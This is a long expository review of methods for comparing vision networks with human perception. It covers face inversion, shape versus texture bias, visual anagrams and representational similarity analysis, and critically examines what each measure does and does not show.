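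Most of the agreement behind these high correlations could come from orientation alone. Suppose a device detects only whether a face is upright, and scores every upright pair 2.73 and every inverted pair 1.09. It would match people's averages exactly but rate all upright faces as equally disturbing. Its correlation with people across the 280 pairs would still be about 0.82. (With two groups of equal size, the correlation is half the gap between the group averages, 1.64 / 2, divided by the standard deviation, which is 1 on this scale.) That is higher than the median generator's correlation and almost as high as the best one's.

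Fukiage dealt with this problem by centring the scores, subtracting the upright average from each upright pair's score and the inverted average from each inverted pair's score. The device's scores then all become zero, so they can't predict people's ratings. The generators' median correlation fell from 0.747 to 0.411 and their best correlation fell to 0.534, but all 25 correlations remained positive. These lower correlations are better evidence of a human-like response because they show that the models' scores partly track which faces people find most spoiled by the flip.

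People still share many judgments about individual faces that the models don't reproduce. When Fukiage randomly split the participants into two halves, the halves' average ratings of upright pairs correlated at 0.82. The median generator's correlation with people on those pairs was 0.49.

Models can show some agreement with people without being trained on a collection of faces. Three of the generators had learned only from ImageNet, and the largest of them had a correlation of 0.577 with people before centring. Greater sensitivity to the flip also didn't always mean closer agreement with people about it. In 20 of the 25 models, the loss responded most strongly to the flip at relatively low noise but agreed best with people at higher noise. Fukiage suggests that models rely on overall layout when pictures are noisier, while with nearly clean pictures the loss also penalises fine detail in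 ways that people don't.

Fukiage also compared the generators with 12 vision encoders, networks such as ResNet-50 and CLIP that turn a picture into an embedding. An encoder's score for each pair was the distance between the embeddings of the original and altered pictures, taken from the layer that agreed best with people's ratings. On faces, the five best encoders had a median correlation of 0.660 with people's ratings before centring, compared with 0.816 for the five best generators. After Fukiage removed what an encoder's scores could predict, the generators' scores still had a median correlation of 0.676 with people's ratings. The encoders' scores had a median correlation of 0.130 after Fukiage removed what a generator's scores could predict.

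This comparison favours the generators in one respect. Encoders are scored by the distance between two embeddings, which measures how much a picture has changed but not whether it looks better or worse, while generators are scored by a difference in loss, which can be positive or negative. An encoder might contain the information needed to judge naturalness even if this distance doesn't measure it, so Fukiage treats the encoder scores as a baseline and not as a limit on what encoders represent.

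To test whether the agreement extends beyond faces, Fukiage used a second set of 288 pairs of computer-generated scenes, swapping two objects' shadows or reflections or reversing the shading on one object. People readily noticed a wrongly turned shadow when the object was a teapot, whose spout points in a definite direction, but tolerated the same error for shapes without such a landmark. The generators showed the same pattern, but the best encoders did not. Across the scenes, the generators' median correlation with people was 0.334, or 0.271 after centring by type of alteration. The best model, a video generator called Wan2.1, fell only from 0.639 to 0.619, so nearly all of its agreement came from differences between scenes with the same type of alteration.

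The clearest disagreement involved the colour of reflections. When an object and its reflection differed slightly in hue, people rated the scene as much less natural, but the generators' loss barely changed. Some of this difference may come from the instructions, which told people, but not the models, to judge whether each reflection matched its object. A person following them would mark down even a small mismatch in colour. But the instructions can't explain why larger models agreed no better with people about which reflections looked unnatural, even though they responded more strongly to wrong reflections in general.

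## Texture, parts and arrangement in object recognition

Researchers have altered pictures of objects in much the same ways as pictures of faces, to test whether a network relies on surface texture, the shape of small parts or how the parts are arranged. They fill one object's outline with another's texture, remove everything but the outline, or cut an object into pieces and rearrange them. In ordinary photographs these cues nearly always agree, like the outline and fur in the earlier example of cats and dogs, so accuracy on those photographs doesn't show which cues a network uses.

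### Silhouettes and scrambled shapes

Early evidence suggested that networks encode shape much as people do. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, gave three convolutional networks drawings of 61 everyday objects in colour, greyscale and silhouette. Thirty people, ten per version, saw each drawing for 100 milliseconds and chose its name from a list of 657. The networks named 80 to 90% of the coloured drawings correctly, although they had learned from photographs. Their accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points without colour and by another 30 on silhouettes. People also did considerably worse on silhouettes, but still better than the networks. Some of the networks' mistakes were reasonable, such as "grasshopper" for a bee, but others were not, such as "whistle" for a lion.

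A second experiment compared how people and networks judge the similarity of nine unfamiliar shapes, which combined three overall proportions (tall, square and wide) with three kinds of contour (spiky, smooth and cube-like). People mostly group these shapes by contour, and so did the top layers of most of the networks. Simpler models, such as one that compares pixels, grouped them by proportion instead. In another test, with letters from six invented fonts, the distances the networks assigned between letters predicted people's similarity ratings as well as any model could, given how much people disagreed with one another.

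In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested VGG-19, a deeper version of VGG-16, on several kinds of pictures that people name easily.

| Pictures | First answer correct | Correct name among first five answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 5 | 8 |
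| 20 glass figurines | 0 | 2 |
| 40 outline drawings | 0 | 2 |
| 40 black silhouettes | 12 | 20 |

VGG-19's wrong answers led Baker and colleagues to suspect that the network used short stretches of contour and ignored the shape as a whole. For example, its answers for a silhouette of a bear drawn mostly in straight lines included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but look nothing like a bear overall.

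To test this, the researchers took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised and rearranged the parts of each. The correct name stayed among the network's first five answers for five of the six. Ten students who saw each picture for one second named 23% of the scrambled objects, compared with 97% of the intact ones. The researchers then kept each object's overall shape but gave it a saw-toothed edge. People still recognised the objects easily, but the network did not.

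Baker and colleagues conclude that such networks have no access to global shape, but six pictures are too few to establish this. The network also had five guesses per picture, while each student had one. VGG-19 gave the correct name 2.26 times more probability, on average, when the object was intact than when its parts were rearranged, so the arrangement had some influence on its output.

The two studies differ more in their interpretations than in their results. In both, networks named a substantial share of silhouettes but fewer than people did. The similarity judgments also leave open whether networks encode overall shape, because spiky and smooth shapes differ in their short stretches of contour. A network that encoded nothing about overall shape could still have grouped Kubilius and colleagues' nine shapes as people did.

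The same doubt applies to newer silhouette tests. Athreya and Malladi, whose 2026 comparison included recent vision-language models, reason that a filled silhouette has no texture or interior detail, so recognising it must depend on its global shape. But Baker and colleagues found that VGG-19 could often name a silhouette even after they had destroyed its global shape. A model could therefore score well on intact silhouettes by relying on local contours, and ruling this out would require testing it on scrambled versions of the same silhouettes.

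Baker and Elder made a subtler change in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* (2022). They cut silhouettes across the middle, mirrored the bottom half and rejoined the halves. Each half keeps its own contours, but a bear's head may face left while its feet face right. They concluded that networks lack the human sensitivity to how parts fit together. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, point out two weaknesses of the method: mirroring half of a symmetrical object, such as a vase, changes nothing, and a plain black silhouette can hide subtle changes in configuration.

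### Recognition from small patches

In 2019, Brendel and Bethge tested whether a network needs to encode the arrangement of parts to do well on ImageNet. They used BagNets, convolutional networks in which each unit receives input from only a small square of the picture. A BagNet adds up the evidence for each category from all the squares, regardless of where they are. It can detect an eye or a patch of fur, but it can't detect that the eye is above the mouth unless both fit in one square.

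A BagNet classifies an image from small squares of it, ignoring how the squares are arranged. With squares 33 pixels wide, each covering about 2% of the image, it classifies 61% of ImageNet images correctly. With squares 9 pixels wide, it still gets 41% right. A network could therefore classify most ImageNet images correctly without encoding how distant parts fit together, so a good ImageNet score is poor evidence that a network encodes this. These results don't show that other networks also ignore arrangement.

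### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues introduced the cue-conflict test, the best-known test of which cue a network prefers, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). Each picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. According to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Geirhos and colleagues used 160 pictures as sources of shape and 48 as sources of texture, spread over 16 categories. A neural network blended each pair by keeping the layout of the shape source and the surface statistics of the texture source. The test set contains 1,280 of the 7,680 possible combinations, and later studies of error consistency also used it.

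The score counts only the pictures for which the answer matches one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues showed people and networks images in which the shape indicated one category and the texture another. People chose the shape about 95% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, chose the texture on 70 to 80% of trials. When the researchers trained networks on pictures with replaced textures, so that texture no longer predicted the category, the networks chose the shape considerably more often.

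Because shape bias is a ratio, it doesn't measure how well a network recognises shapes. Kim and colleagues compare two hypothetical networks, one that gives the shape answer on 8% of pictures and the texture answer on 2%, and another that gives them on 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 0.8. In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, VGG-19's first answer matched the shape of five pictures and the texture of four. Its shape bias was therefore 0.56, although it recognised only one shape in eight.

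Doshi and colleagues use a corrected score, the square root of the product of the shape bias and the share of all pictures that get the shape answer. The table gives both scores for Kim and colleagues' two networks and for a third, invented network before and after it loses most of its sensitivity to texture.

| Network | Shape answers, of 100 pictures | Texture answers | Shape bias | Corrected score |
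|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises little | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Recognises both cues often | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Invented, before | 30 | 60 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Invented, after | 30 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

The correction distinguishes between the first two networks. But both of the invented network's scores rise after the change, even though it recognises exactly as many shapes as before, because it gives texture answers less often.

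This also happens with real networks. In cue-conflict pictures, the texture usually covers the background as well as the object. When Doshi and colleagues removed the background texture, corrected scores rose substantially across 86 networks, though the networks and the objects' shapes were unchanged. Removing it raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on pictures with replaced textures did. That training may therefore have raised scores largely by making networks less sensitive to texture.

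Kim and colleagues found problems with the pictures too. They asked 88 people to identify the shape in some pictures and the texture in others, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, so many of the textures aren't clear even to people. The scoring rule also affects the results. When convolutional networks' answers could come from any of their 1,000 categories, they gave the shape answer on 4% of the pictures and the texture answer on 21%. When answers were limited to the test's own categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. From these averages, the shape bias would be 0.16 under the first rule and 0.40 under the second.

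A network could also give mostly shape answers in this test by relying on short stretches of contour rather than overall shape, as Baker and colleagues suspected VGG-19 of doing. Kim and colleagues found that, across many networks, success with the shapes in the conflict pictures correlated with success on pictures of edges but not on silhouettes.

One alternative is to test each cue separately. Kim and colleagues built a set of 6,000 pictures from 20 categories, ten with a distinctive shape, such as clocks, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. A network scores 1 if it ranks the correct name first among all its answers, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Because shape and texture are scored separately, a network's shape score can rise only if it recognises shapes better. But the two scores come from different objects, so the set is better for comparing two networks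 on shape than for comparing one network's use of shape and texture.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture or colour in pictures, one cue at a time, and tested both people and networks on them. This method doesn't force a choice between cues, so it can show that a network depends on several. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape rather than texture, and that newer designs and training methods considerably reduce the reliance on local shape. Networks trained for medical images relied more on colour, and those trained for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

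Some current networks have a shape bias close to people's, and researchers still treat raising it as a goal. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, reports success with training modelled on how human vision develops. Figures from different papers may not be comparable, because that study takes the median of the scores for each category, Doshi and colleagues use their corrected score, and Kim and colleagues object to the restricted choice of categories. Even a human-like score would show only that a network prefers shape to texture about as often as people do, not how well it recognises shapes or whether it encodes their overall arrangement.

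### Two animals made of the same pieces

Doshi and colleagues designed a test that a classifier can't pass using only texture and local parts. It uses visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces in different arrangements. For instance, one set of pieces forms a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

The researchers made these pairs with an image generator, which produces a picture by starting with random noise and removing it little by little:

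1. The program starts with a square of noise, divides it into a grid of four by four pieces and picks a random way to rearrange them.
2. The generator estimates which part of the picture is noise, given that the picture should show a wolf.
3. The program rearranges the pieces, and the generator estimates the noise again, given that the rearranged picture should show an elephant. The program then moves the pieces of this second estimate back to their original places.
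4. The program combines the two estimates, removes a little noise accordingly and returns to step 2.

The resulting picture is a compromise that looks like a wolf with its parts in one order and an elephant with them in the other. The prompts specified simple black paint on a grey background for every animal, so texture doesn't distinguish the animals. The set has 72 pairs, or 144 pictures, and covers nine animals: bear, rabbit, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf.

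The Configural Shape Score, or CSS, is the share of pairs in which a model names both pictures correctly:

CSS = pairs with both pictures correct / all pairs

A model that guesses has a 1 in 9 chance of being right about each picture and a 1 in 81 chance of being right about both. Its expected score is about 1.2%, or slightly less than one correct pair out of 72.

Scoring pairs instead of single pictures matters because the two pictures in a pair contain the same pieces, so a model that ignores their arrangement has to give both the same label. If it labels both "wolf", it is right about the wolf and wrong about the elephant. With one correct label in every pair, it would name half of the 144 pictures correctly, far more than the 16 expected from guessing, but its CSS would be zero because it would never get both pictures in a pair right. A model that gets both right in 36 pairs and neither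 in the other 36 would also name half of the pictures correctly, but its CSS would be 50%.

Weakening a network's response to texture can raise its shape bias but not this score. A network can still score low for reasons other than arrangement, for example if it can't recognise painted animals at all. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring models can name single pictures from the set, so the main difficulty is getting both pictures in a pair right.

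### Equal accuracy, different scores

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and hybrids. Human participants saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, then half a second of noise, and then chose one of nine icons. The best models came close to the human score, while the worst were near chance. The table gives some of the results.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | CSS | Pairs correct, of 72 |
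|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 41.38% | 2.78% | 2 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel squares | 55.08% | 1.38% | 1 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 61.28% | 5.5% | 4 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 76.35% | 23.61% | 17 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, language-aligned | 74.96% | 77.78% | 56 |
| DINOv2-B/14, self-supervised | 84.1% | 61.11% | 44 |

The most informative comparison is between the supervised ViT-B/16 and SigLIP, a language-aligned network like CLIP. Both are vision transformers of the same size, with patches 16 pixels wide. The supervised network is more accurate on ImageNet by less than 1.5 points, yet it solves only 17 pairs, while SigLIP solves 56.

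Doshi and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to training that links parts of a picture to the whole. In DINOv2's training, for example, the network must encode a small crop of a picture in much the same way as a larger view of it. Captions may have a similar effect, because a caption usually describes the whole picture while the network often receives only a crop. Networks that learn by filling in hidden pixels benefit less, perhaps because they can often fill the gap using only nearby pixels.

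The comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method, though. SigLIP was trained on a far larger and more varied set of pictures, which probably included many more paintings and drawings than ImageNet does. The researchers also obtained the two networks' answers differently. They used the supervised network's final classification layer, but for SigLIP they compared the picture's embedding with the embeddings of the category names.

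A transformer's CSS also depends heavily on how it encodes position. A transformer has no information about where its patches came from unless its designers add some. The standard ViT-B/16 learns a separate code for each location, while other versions encode the distance and direction between patches. Supervised networks that encode distance and direction had a CSS of 39% with one method and between 49% and 53% with others, compared with 24% for the standard version. Changing the position encoding can therefore more than double the score without captions or self-supervision. These results fit poorly with the summary in *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) that supervised transformers fail the test even when they match the high-scoring networks in accuracy.

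Doshi and colleagues tried three training methods that substantially increased shape bias but raised the CSS little or not at all. The methods were training on pictures with replaced textures, training on adversarial images, and silencing all but the most active units in each layer. Across the 86 models, the correlation between shape bias and the CSS was 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

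Doshi and colleagues later made 1,440 new pairs, and the scores on these correlated at 0.99 with the original scores. This largely removes the worry that 72 pairs are too few to rank the models. The scores still depend on one image generator and on nine animals in black paint. The generator adjusts each picture until it fits the generator's own encoding of a wolf or an elephant, which may favour models that learned from similar pictures and captions.

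A human-like CSS also doesn't show that a model uses arrangement the way people do. One observer might solve a pair by perceiving the whole animal at once, and another by noticing that a piece with an ear lies above a piece with an eye. Measuring error consistency on the anagrams would be a first step towards distinguishing these strategies.

### Distant patches and the seams between pieces

Doshi and colleagues also investigated what processing produces high scores. A transformer updates the embedding of each image patch using those of other patches, through an operation called attention. DINOv2-B/14 divides a picture into 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide, and repeats this operation in a series of blocks. The researchers restricted attention in one block at a time, so that a patch could receive information either only from patches within one or two steps or only from patches further away.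 A separate summary embedding, on which the final answer depends, could always receive information from every patch.

The CSS fell sharply when only nearby patches were available but hardly changed when only distant ones were. The drop was largest when the restriction to nearby patches applied to the middle blocks. The supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches. Doshi and colleagues conclude that high scores require long-range interactions in the middle of the network.

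The two conditions differ in how many patches they remove, as well as in how far away those patches are. A patch away from the border has only 13 patches, including itself, within two steps along rows and columns. The first condition therefore removed about 243 of 256 sources of information, and the second removed only 13. To isolate the effect of distance, the researchers could let each patch receive information from only 13 patches, all of them distant. Some of the interactions called "long-range" also take place within a single puzzle piece, since two steps are 28 pixels and a piece is 64 pixels wide.

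Another concern is that models might solve the anagrams without encoding the overall arrangement. Rearranging the pieces creates new edges and corners where they meet, and these seams could reveal the answer. In a picture of the size the networks receive, about three-quarters of all 33-pixel squares cross at least one seam, yet the BagNet that uses squares of this size solved only four pairs. Guessing would solve four or more about 1% of the time, so the seams may help slightly, but they can't account for 56 pairs. This argument covers only clues that fit into a small square. A stronger network could still combine two or three neighbouring pieces without encoding the whole animal.

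Evidence about embeddings comes from 180 pairs of pictures: 60 of different animals made of the same pieces, 60 of different animals made of different pieces, and 60 of the same animal made of different pieces. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a language-aligned transformer with a CSS of 77.78%, embeddings were most alike for pictures that shared their pieces. In the last layers, they were most alike for pictures of the same animal, and sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, whose CSS is 16.67%, embeddings of pictures with the same pieces remained the most alike through the last layer.

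ResNet-50 therefore places a wolf closer to an elephant made of the same pieces than to another wolf. Across all the models, those with a higher CSS had last-layer embeddings that depended more on the animal (a correlation of 0.80) and less on the pieces (−0.70). Some of this relationship is expected, because a network can hardly classify the animals correctly unless its last layer distinguishes them. But the relationship was even stronger among versions of DINOv2, which learns its embeddings without category labels.

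### Learning to use arrangement

Jang, Sinha and Boix, in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition in neural networks* (2025), treat configural processing as a strategy that makes recognition more robust. Doshi and colleagues group this paper with studies that mostly use artificial images or train networks specifically for the task. Such studies can show that a network design can learn to use arrangement, but not that ordinary training on photographs will lead it to do so. The 86 models are better evidence of what ordinary training produces, because none of them was trained on anagrams.

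The results for those models suggest that networks that rely more on arrangement are also more robust. The CSS correlated at 0.81 with accuracy on noisy pictures, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. It also correlated at 0.76 with relying on the object instead of the background, compared with 0.32 for shape bias. These correlations can't show that using arrangement makes a network robust, because larger and more varied training sets could produce both.

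Researchers can also discourage a network from relying on local cues. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Holistic Vision in Deep Neural Networks*, trained an ordinary convolutional network alongside a BagNet and penalised overlap between their internal encodings. The training images were coloured handwritten digits that could be identified by either shape or colour. When the researchers shuffled the colours after training, the BagNet's accuracy fell to chance (10%), while the other network still identified 42.6% of the digits. When they removed the shapes and kept the colours, the BagNet identified 80% and the other network 22%. The penalty had pushed the other network towards shape, although it still misidentified more than half of the digits when the colours were shuffled.

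## Comparing the internal distances between images

Doshi and colleagues compared the embeddings of 180 specially chosen pairs of pictures. Researchers can also compare every pair in a large set, to check whether pictures that are close together in a network's embedding are also close together for people. They usually do this with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which works like Laakso and Cottrell's comparison of two networks, but with human data in place of one network. *Higher-order Comparisons of Sentence Encoder Representations* (2019) traces the idea to Shepard and Chipman, who in 1970 called a match between two patterns of similarity a "second-order isomorphism".

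### The method, worked with three birds

1. The researcher presents the same pictures to a network and to people.
2. She records one layer's embedding of each picture and calculates the distance between every two embeddings.
3. She obtains a distance for every pair from people too. They can rate how different two pictures look, arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones lie close together, or view them in a brain scanner. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. A region's pattern of activity across its voxels then plays the part of an embedding.
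4. She correlates the two lists of distances.
5. She compares the correlation with the noise ceiling, the highest score that any model could reach given how far people disagree with one another.

*What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code* explains the method with a robin, a sparrow and a penguin. Suppose people rate the differences between these birds from 0 to 10, and a network with two units encodes the robin as (1, 2), the sparrow as (1, 4) and the penguin as (9, 8). A second model records only the percentage of each bird that is brown, which is 60 for the robin, 80 for the sparrow and 0 for the penguin.

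| Distance between | People | Network | Colour-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and sparrow | 1 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Robin and penguin | 8 | 10.0 | 60 |
| Sparrow and penguin | 9 | 8.9 | 80 |
| Correlation with people | | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The colour-only model has no information about beaks, wings or flight, yet it scores slightly higher than the network because the two birds that people find most alike both happen to be brown.

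Suppose a magpie replaces the sparrow. A magpie is a songbird like the robin but black and white like the penguin. People might give distances of 3 for the robin and magpie, 8 for the robin and penguin, and 7 for the magpie and penguin. The colour-only model's distances for the same pairs are 60, 60 and 0, so its correlation with people falls to −0.33 even though the model hasn't changed.

The score also depends on the type of correlation. Many researchers correlate the ranks of the distances rather than the distances themselves. In the original example, this would lower the network's score to 0.5, because the network places the robin, not the sparrow, furthest from the penguin. The colour-only model's score would rise to 1. With hundreds of pictures, a single swap in the ranking would affect the score much less.

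### How high a score could be

The odd-one-out task shows the noise ceiling most clearly. People look at three pictures and choose the one that fits least well. The network's choice is the picture left out when the researcher pairs the two with the most similar embeddings. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that people agree with one another only 67.22% of the time on a large collection of such triplets, so no model can be expected to match people's choices more often than that. Guessing would match them 33.3% of the time, so a network that matches people on 50% of triplets is about halfway between guessing and the ceiling.

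In brain recordings, scanner noise lowers the ceiling further, by an amount that varies between brain areas. Jiahui, Feilong and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling naturalistic face processing in humans with deep convolutional neural networks*, found ceilings above 0.7 in some face-processing areas at the back of the brain and between about 0.1 and 0.4 in areas further forward. A correlation of 0.1 could therefore be close to the ceiling in one area and far below it in another.

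A ceiling based on agreement between people also leaves out how each person differs from the others. When Daube and colleagues fitted their models to one person's ratings of faces, the models predicted those ratings better than other people's ratings did, because each participant had their own consistent way of judging. A model that reaches the usual ceiling has captured what people share, but it may have used the wrong features to do so, like the colour-only model.

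### Fitting a map from the network to the brain

Many brain studies instead use linear encoding. The researcher fits weights that predict one voxel's activity from the network's activations, then does the same for every other voxel. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity.

The two methods can disagree sharply. Suppose a voxel's activity is 1 for the robin, 2 for the sparrow and 9 for the penguin. A network encodes the birds as (1, 50), (2, 10) and (9, 48), where the first unit responds to the bird and the second to the brightness of the background. A map that weights the first unit by 1 and the second by 0 predicts the voxel perfectly. But the backgrounds dominate the network's distances, which are 40.0 between robin and sparrow, 8.2 between robin and penguin, and 38.6 between sparrow and penguin. The voxel's distances for the same pairs are 1, 8 and 7, which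 gives an RSA score of −0.64.

RSA weights each unit by how much its activation varies, so a strong signal unrelated to the task can hide a match. Linear encoding can ignore any unit that doesn't help, so it may give a high score to a network that mostly encodes other things. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* points out that similar results can come from small, unrepresentative groups of units. Standard scores also can't distinguish networks that share the same circuits from networks that merely produce the same overall output. Flexible maps also fit too easily. With three birds, two weights and a constant can reproduce almost any set of responses, so researchers fit the map on some pictures and test it on others.

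For odd-one-out choices, *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports both the accuracy of the original embeddings and the accuracy after a linear transformation fitted to people's choices, tested on pictures not used in the fitting. The difference between these scores indicates how much of the mismatch comes from how the network weights each feature.

Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, applied both linear encoding and RSA to written descriptions of pictures. Eight people had viewed 906 photographs in a scanner, without captions. For each photograph, the researchers took one caption from human annotators and five from vision-language models, and converted them into embeddings with language models trained only on text. They then tried to predict from these embeddings the activity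 in areas of the visual system that respond to faces, bodies or places.

The best captions predicted this activity almost as well as vision networks that had processed the photographs. By RSA, the two did about equally well, although both accounted for less than half of the explainable variance. Some captions matched people's judgments of the photographs' similarity better than any vision network did.

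The embedding of one caption, "A train coming down the tracks in the country," contains nothing about the train's outline or its position in the picture. A system can therefore predict high-level visual areas well without encoding images at all as people do. The scores still suggest that these areas encode a good deal about what a picture shows. The captions also came from people and models that had processed the photographs, so they already reflect some visual processing. But if a text model can score almost as well as a vision network, the vision network's score is weak evidence about how it represents images.

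The choice of method also changed which captions performed better. In brain areas that respond to places, all five kinds of machine-written caption predicted activity better than the human ones. Under RSA with one of the language models, four of the five did worse than the human captions. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) treats this as a general problem for RSA. Different measures of similarity match the network to the brain through different mechanisms, and the framework does not determine which of them matters for recognising objects.

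### Matching distances from different features

Dujmović and colleagues call it a "mimic effect" when a model and people have similar distances for different reasons, as the colour-only model and people did. They call it a "modulation effect" when changing the pictures changes the score, as with the magpie. They produced both effects in full-sized networks.

The researchers trained one copy of VGG-16 on small photographs from ten categories. They trained other copies on the same photographs with one added pixel, whose location indicated the category. These copies classified the photographs perfectly when the pixel was present but performed close to chance without it, so they had learned almost nothing about the objects. In one version, the researchers chose the ten pixel locations so that the distances between them corresponded to the distances between categories in the ordinary network.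 The RSA score between the network trained on this version and the ordinary one was nearly as high as the score between two ordinary networks. When the locations had no relation to those distances, the score was much lower.

The same method worked with recordings from monkeys' brains. A network that relied only on a small patch in each picture matched the distances between images in these recordings as well as a network trained on ImageNet and the unaltered pictures did. However, the researchers had to know those distances in advance to place the patches, and ordinary photographs aren't arranged that way. In a last experiment, they placed pixels using only the hierarchy of categories, with the pixels for faces near those for bodies and the pixels for living things far from those for objects. A network trained on these pixels matched human fMRI data as well as an ordinary network did, while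 one trained on randomly placed pixels did significantly worse.

These networks received pictures with pixels or patches that the monkeys and people had never seen, so the experiments don't establish that earlier studies went wrong in this way. Dujmović and colleagues accept that showing this would require finding the actual confound, which is hard in photographs. But the last experiment makes a confound plausible. Dogs resemble cats more than ships in shape, colour and texture, so systems that encode different ones of these features are likely to have similar distances between images.

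Similarity among the pictures can also raise scores between untrained networks, because two pictures with similar pixels tend to have similar embeddings even when a network's weights are random. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) corrects a related measure for this effect. In a demonstration with 20 pictures, the corrected similarity of the first layers was 0.43 between two random networks and 0.72 between a pretrained network and a fine-tuned one.

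Low scores can also mislead. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four units that encode a direction. Each has a preferred direction, 90° from the next. A unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the stimulus, or zero if the angle exceeds 90°. Suppose the stimuli are up, right, down and left. If the preferred directions are the same four, each stimulus activates one unit, and any two stimuli are 1.41 apart. If the preferred directions all turn by 45°, each stimulus activates two units at 0.71. Up and right then share an active unit and are 1 apart, while up and down are still 1.41 apart. RSA would count the two codes as different, even though a simple readout recovers the direction perfectly from either and both are equally good for any task that treats all directions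 alike.

Training can have a similar effect. Networks represent one feature more strongly than another even when they have to report both, according to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). As a result, RSA scores between networks are a poor guide to which tasks they share.

### Finding out which features produce the match

A single score doesn't show what a network and people have in common, so some researchers look for the features behind it. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) does this for 4.7 million odd-one-out choices. It identifies a small set of dimensions that accounts for people's choices, and another set for the choices implied by VGG-16's embeddings. People's dimensions mostly concerned what things are, whereas VGG-16's were more often visual. The similarities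 for people and for VGG-16 had an overall correlation of 0.55, so they shared about 30% of their variance. Even when the choices agreed, they could depend on different dimensions. For example, a person might pick the penguin out of the three birds because it can't fly, while VGG-16 might pick it because it is black and white.

VGG-16 is an old network, and training newer ones on human knowledge can bring them closer to people. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) reports that networks trained this way matched human judgments better and also performed better on unfamiliar kinds of data. The improvement on unfamiliar data is more informative, because training a network to agree with people should increase its agreement with them whatever features it uses.

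In Jiahui and colleagues' study of faces, how closely networks matched people depended heavily on which layer was compared. The researchers used 707 four-second videos of strangers. People arranged up to 59 of these at a time so that similar faces lay close together, and the researchers compared the arrangements with the distances in three convolutional networks trained to identify faces. The correlations came close to the noise ceiling in layers somewhat before the end but were much weaker in the final layers, which the networks use to tell people apart. The researchers also combined these networks with others trained on objects. The best layers of both kinds together explained 27.5% of the variance in people's distances, nearly all of it due to the face-trained networks. The final layers together explained only 5.4%, most of it due to the object-trained networks.

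People had grouped the faces mainly by gender, then by age and ethnicity, and the earlier layers encoded these attributes most strongly. Any system that encodes them would do fairly well on this test, even if it couldn't distinguish two women of the same age and ethnicity. For face matching, it is more relevant to compare the networks' distances with similarity ratings based on features that distinguish individuals. When Jiahui and colleagues asked people for such ratings, the ratings correlated only very weakly with the networks' distances.

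The networks did worse against the fMRI recordings. In brain areas that respond to faces, correlations with every network layer were below 0.1, against an average ceiling of about 0.4. Networks trained on objects did about as well as those trained on faces. Jiahui and colleagues suggest that the brain's response also reflects movement and social judgments, such as whether a stranger looks trustworthy. The networks could hardly capture movement, because the researchers averaged each network's embeddings over the 120 frames of a video. People's arrangements also correlated with the brain recordings at less than 0.1, so we can't conclude from the networks' low correlations alone that they judge faces differently from people.

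Daube and colleagues tested for feature equivalence more directly. On each of 1,800 trials, 14 people saw six random computer-generated faces, chose the one most like a particular colleague and rated the resemblance on a six-point scale. The five networks had the same basic design but were trained differently. Three learned to tell people apart, and one of these also learned to classify attributes such as age and lighting. The other two learned to reconstruct the picture, but one of them always had to show the face from the front.

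For each person, the researchers fitted a linear map from a network's embeddings to the ratings. They then measured how much the network's success at predicting the ratings overlapped, trial by trial, with that of the face's 3D shape alone. The two reconstruction networks predicted people best, and networks that predicted better also overlapped more with 3D shape. Surface texture couldn't predict the ratings. The overlap with 3D shape is stronger evidence than a high score because it identifies a feature that both the people and the network depended on.

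The test couldn't clearly separate a simple statistical summary of the pixels from the best networks, which did only slightly better. So Daube and colleagues turned the faces 30° to either side, aged them to 80 or changed their sex, and tested 12 new people. The pixel summary did poorly on the turned faces, but slightly better than the best network on the aged ones. Across all the tests, the network that reconstructed frontal views matched people's responses most closely.

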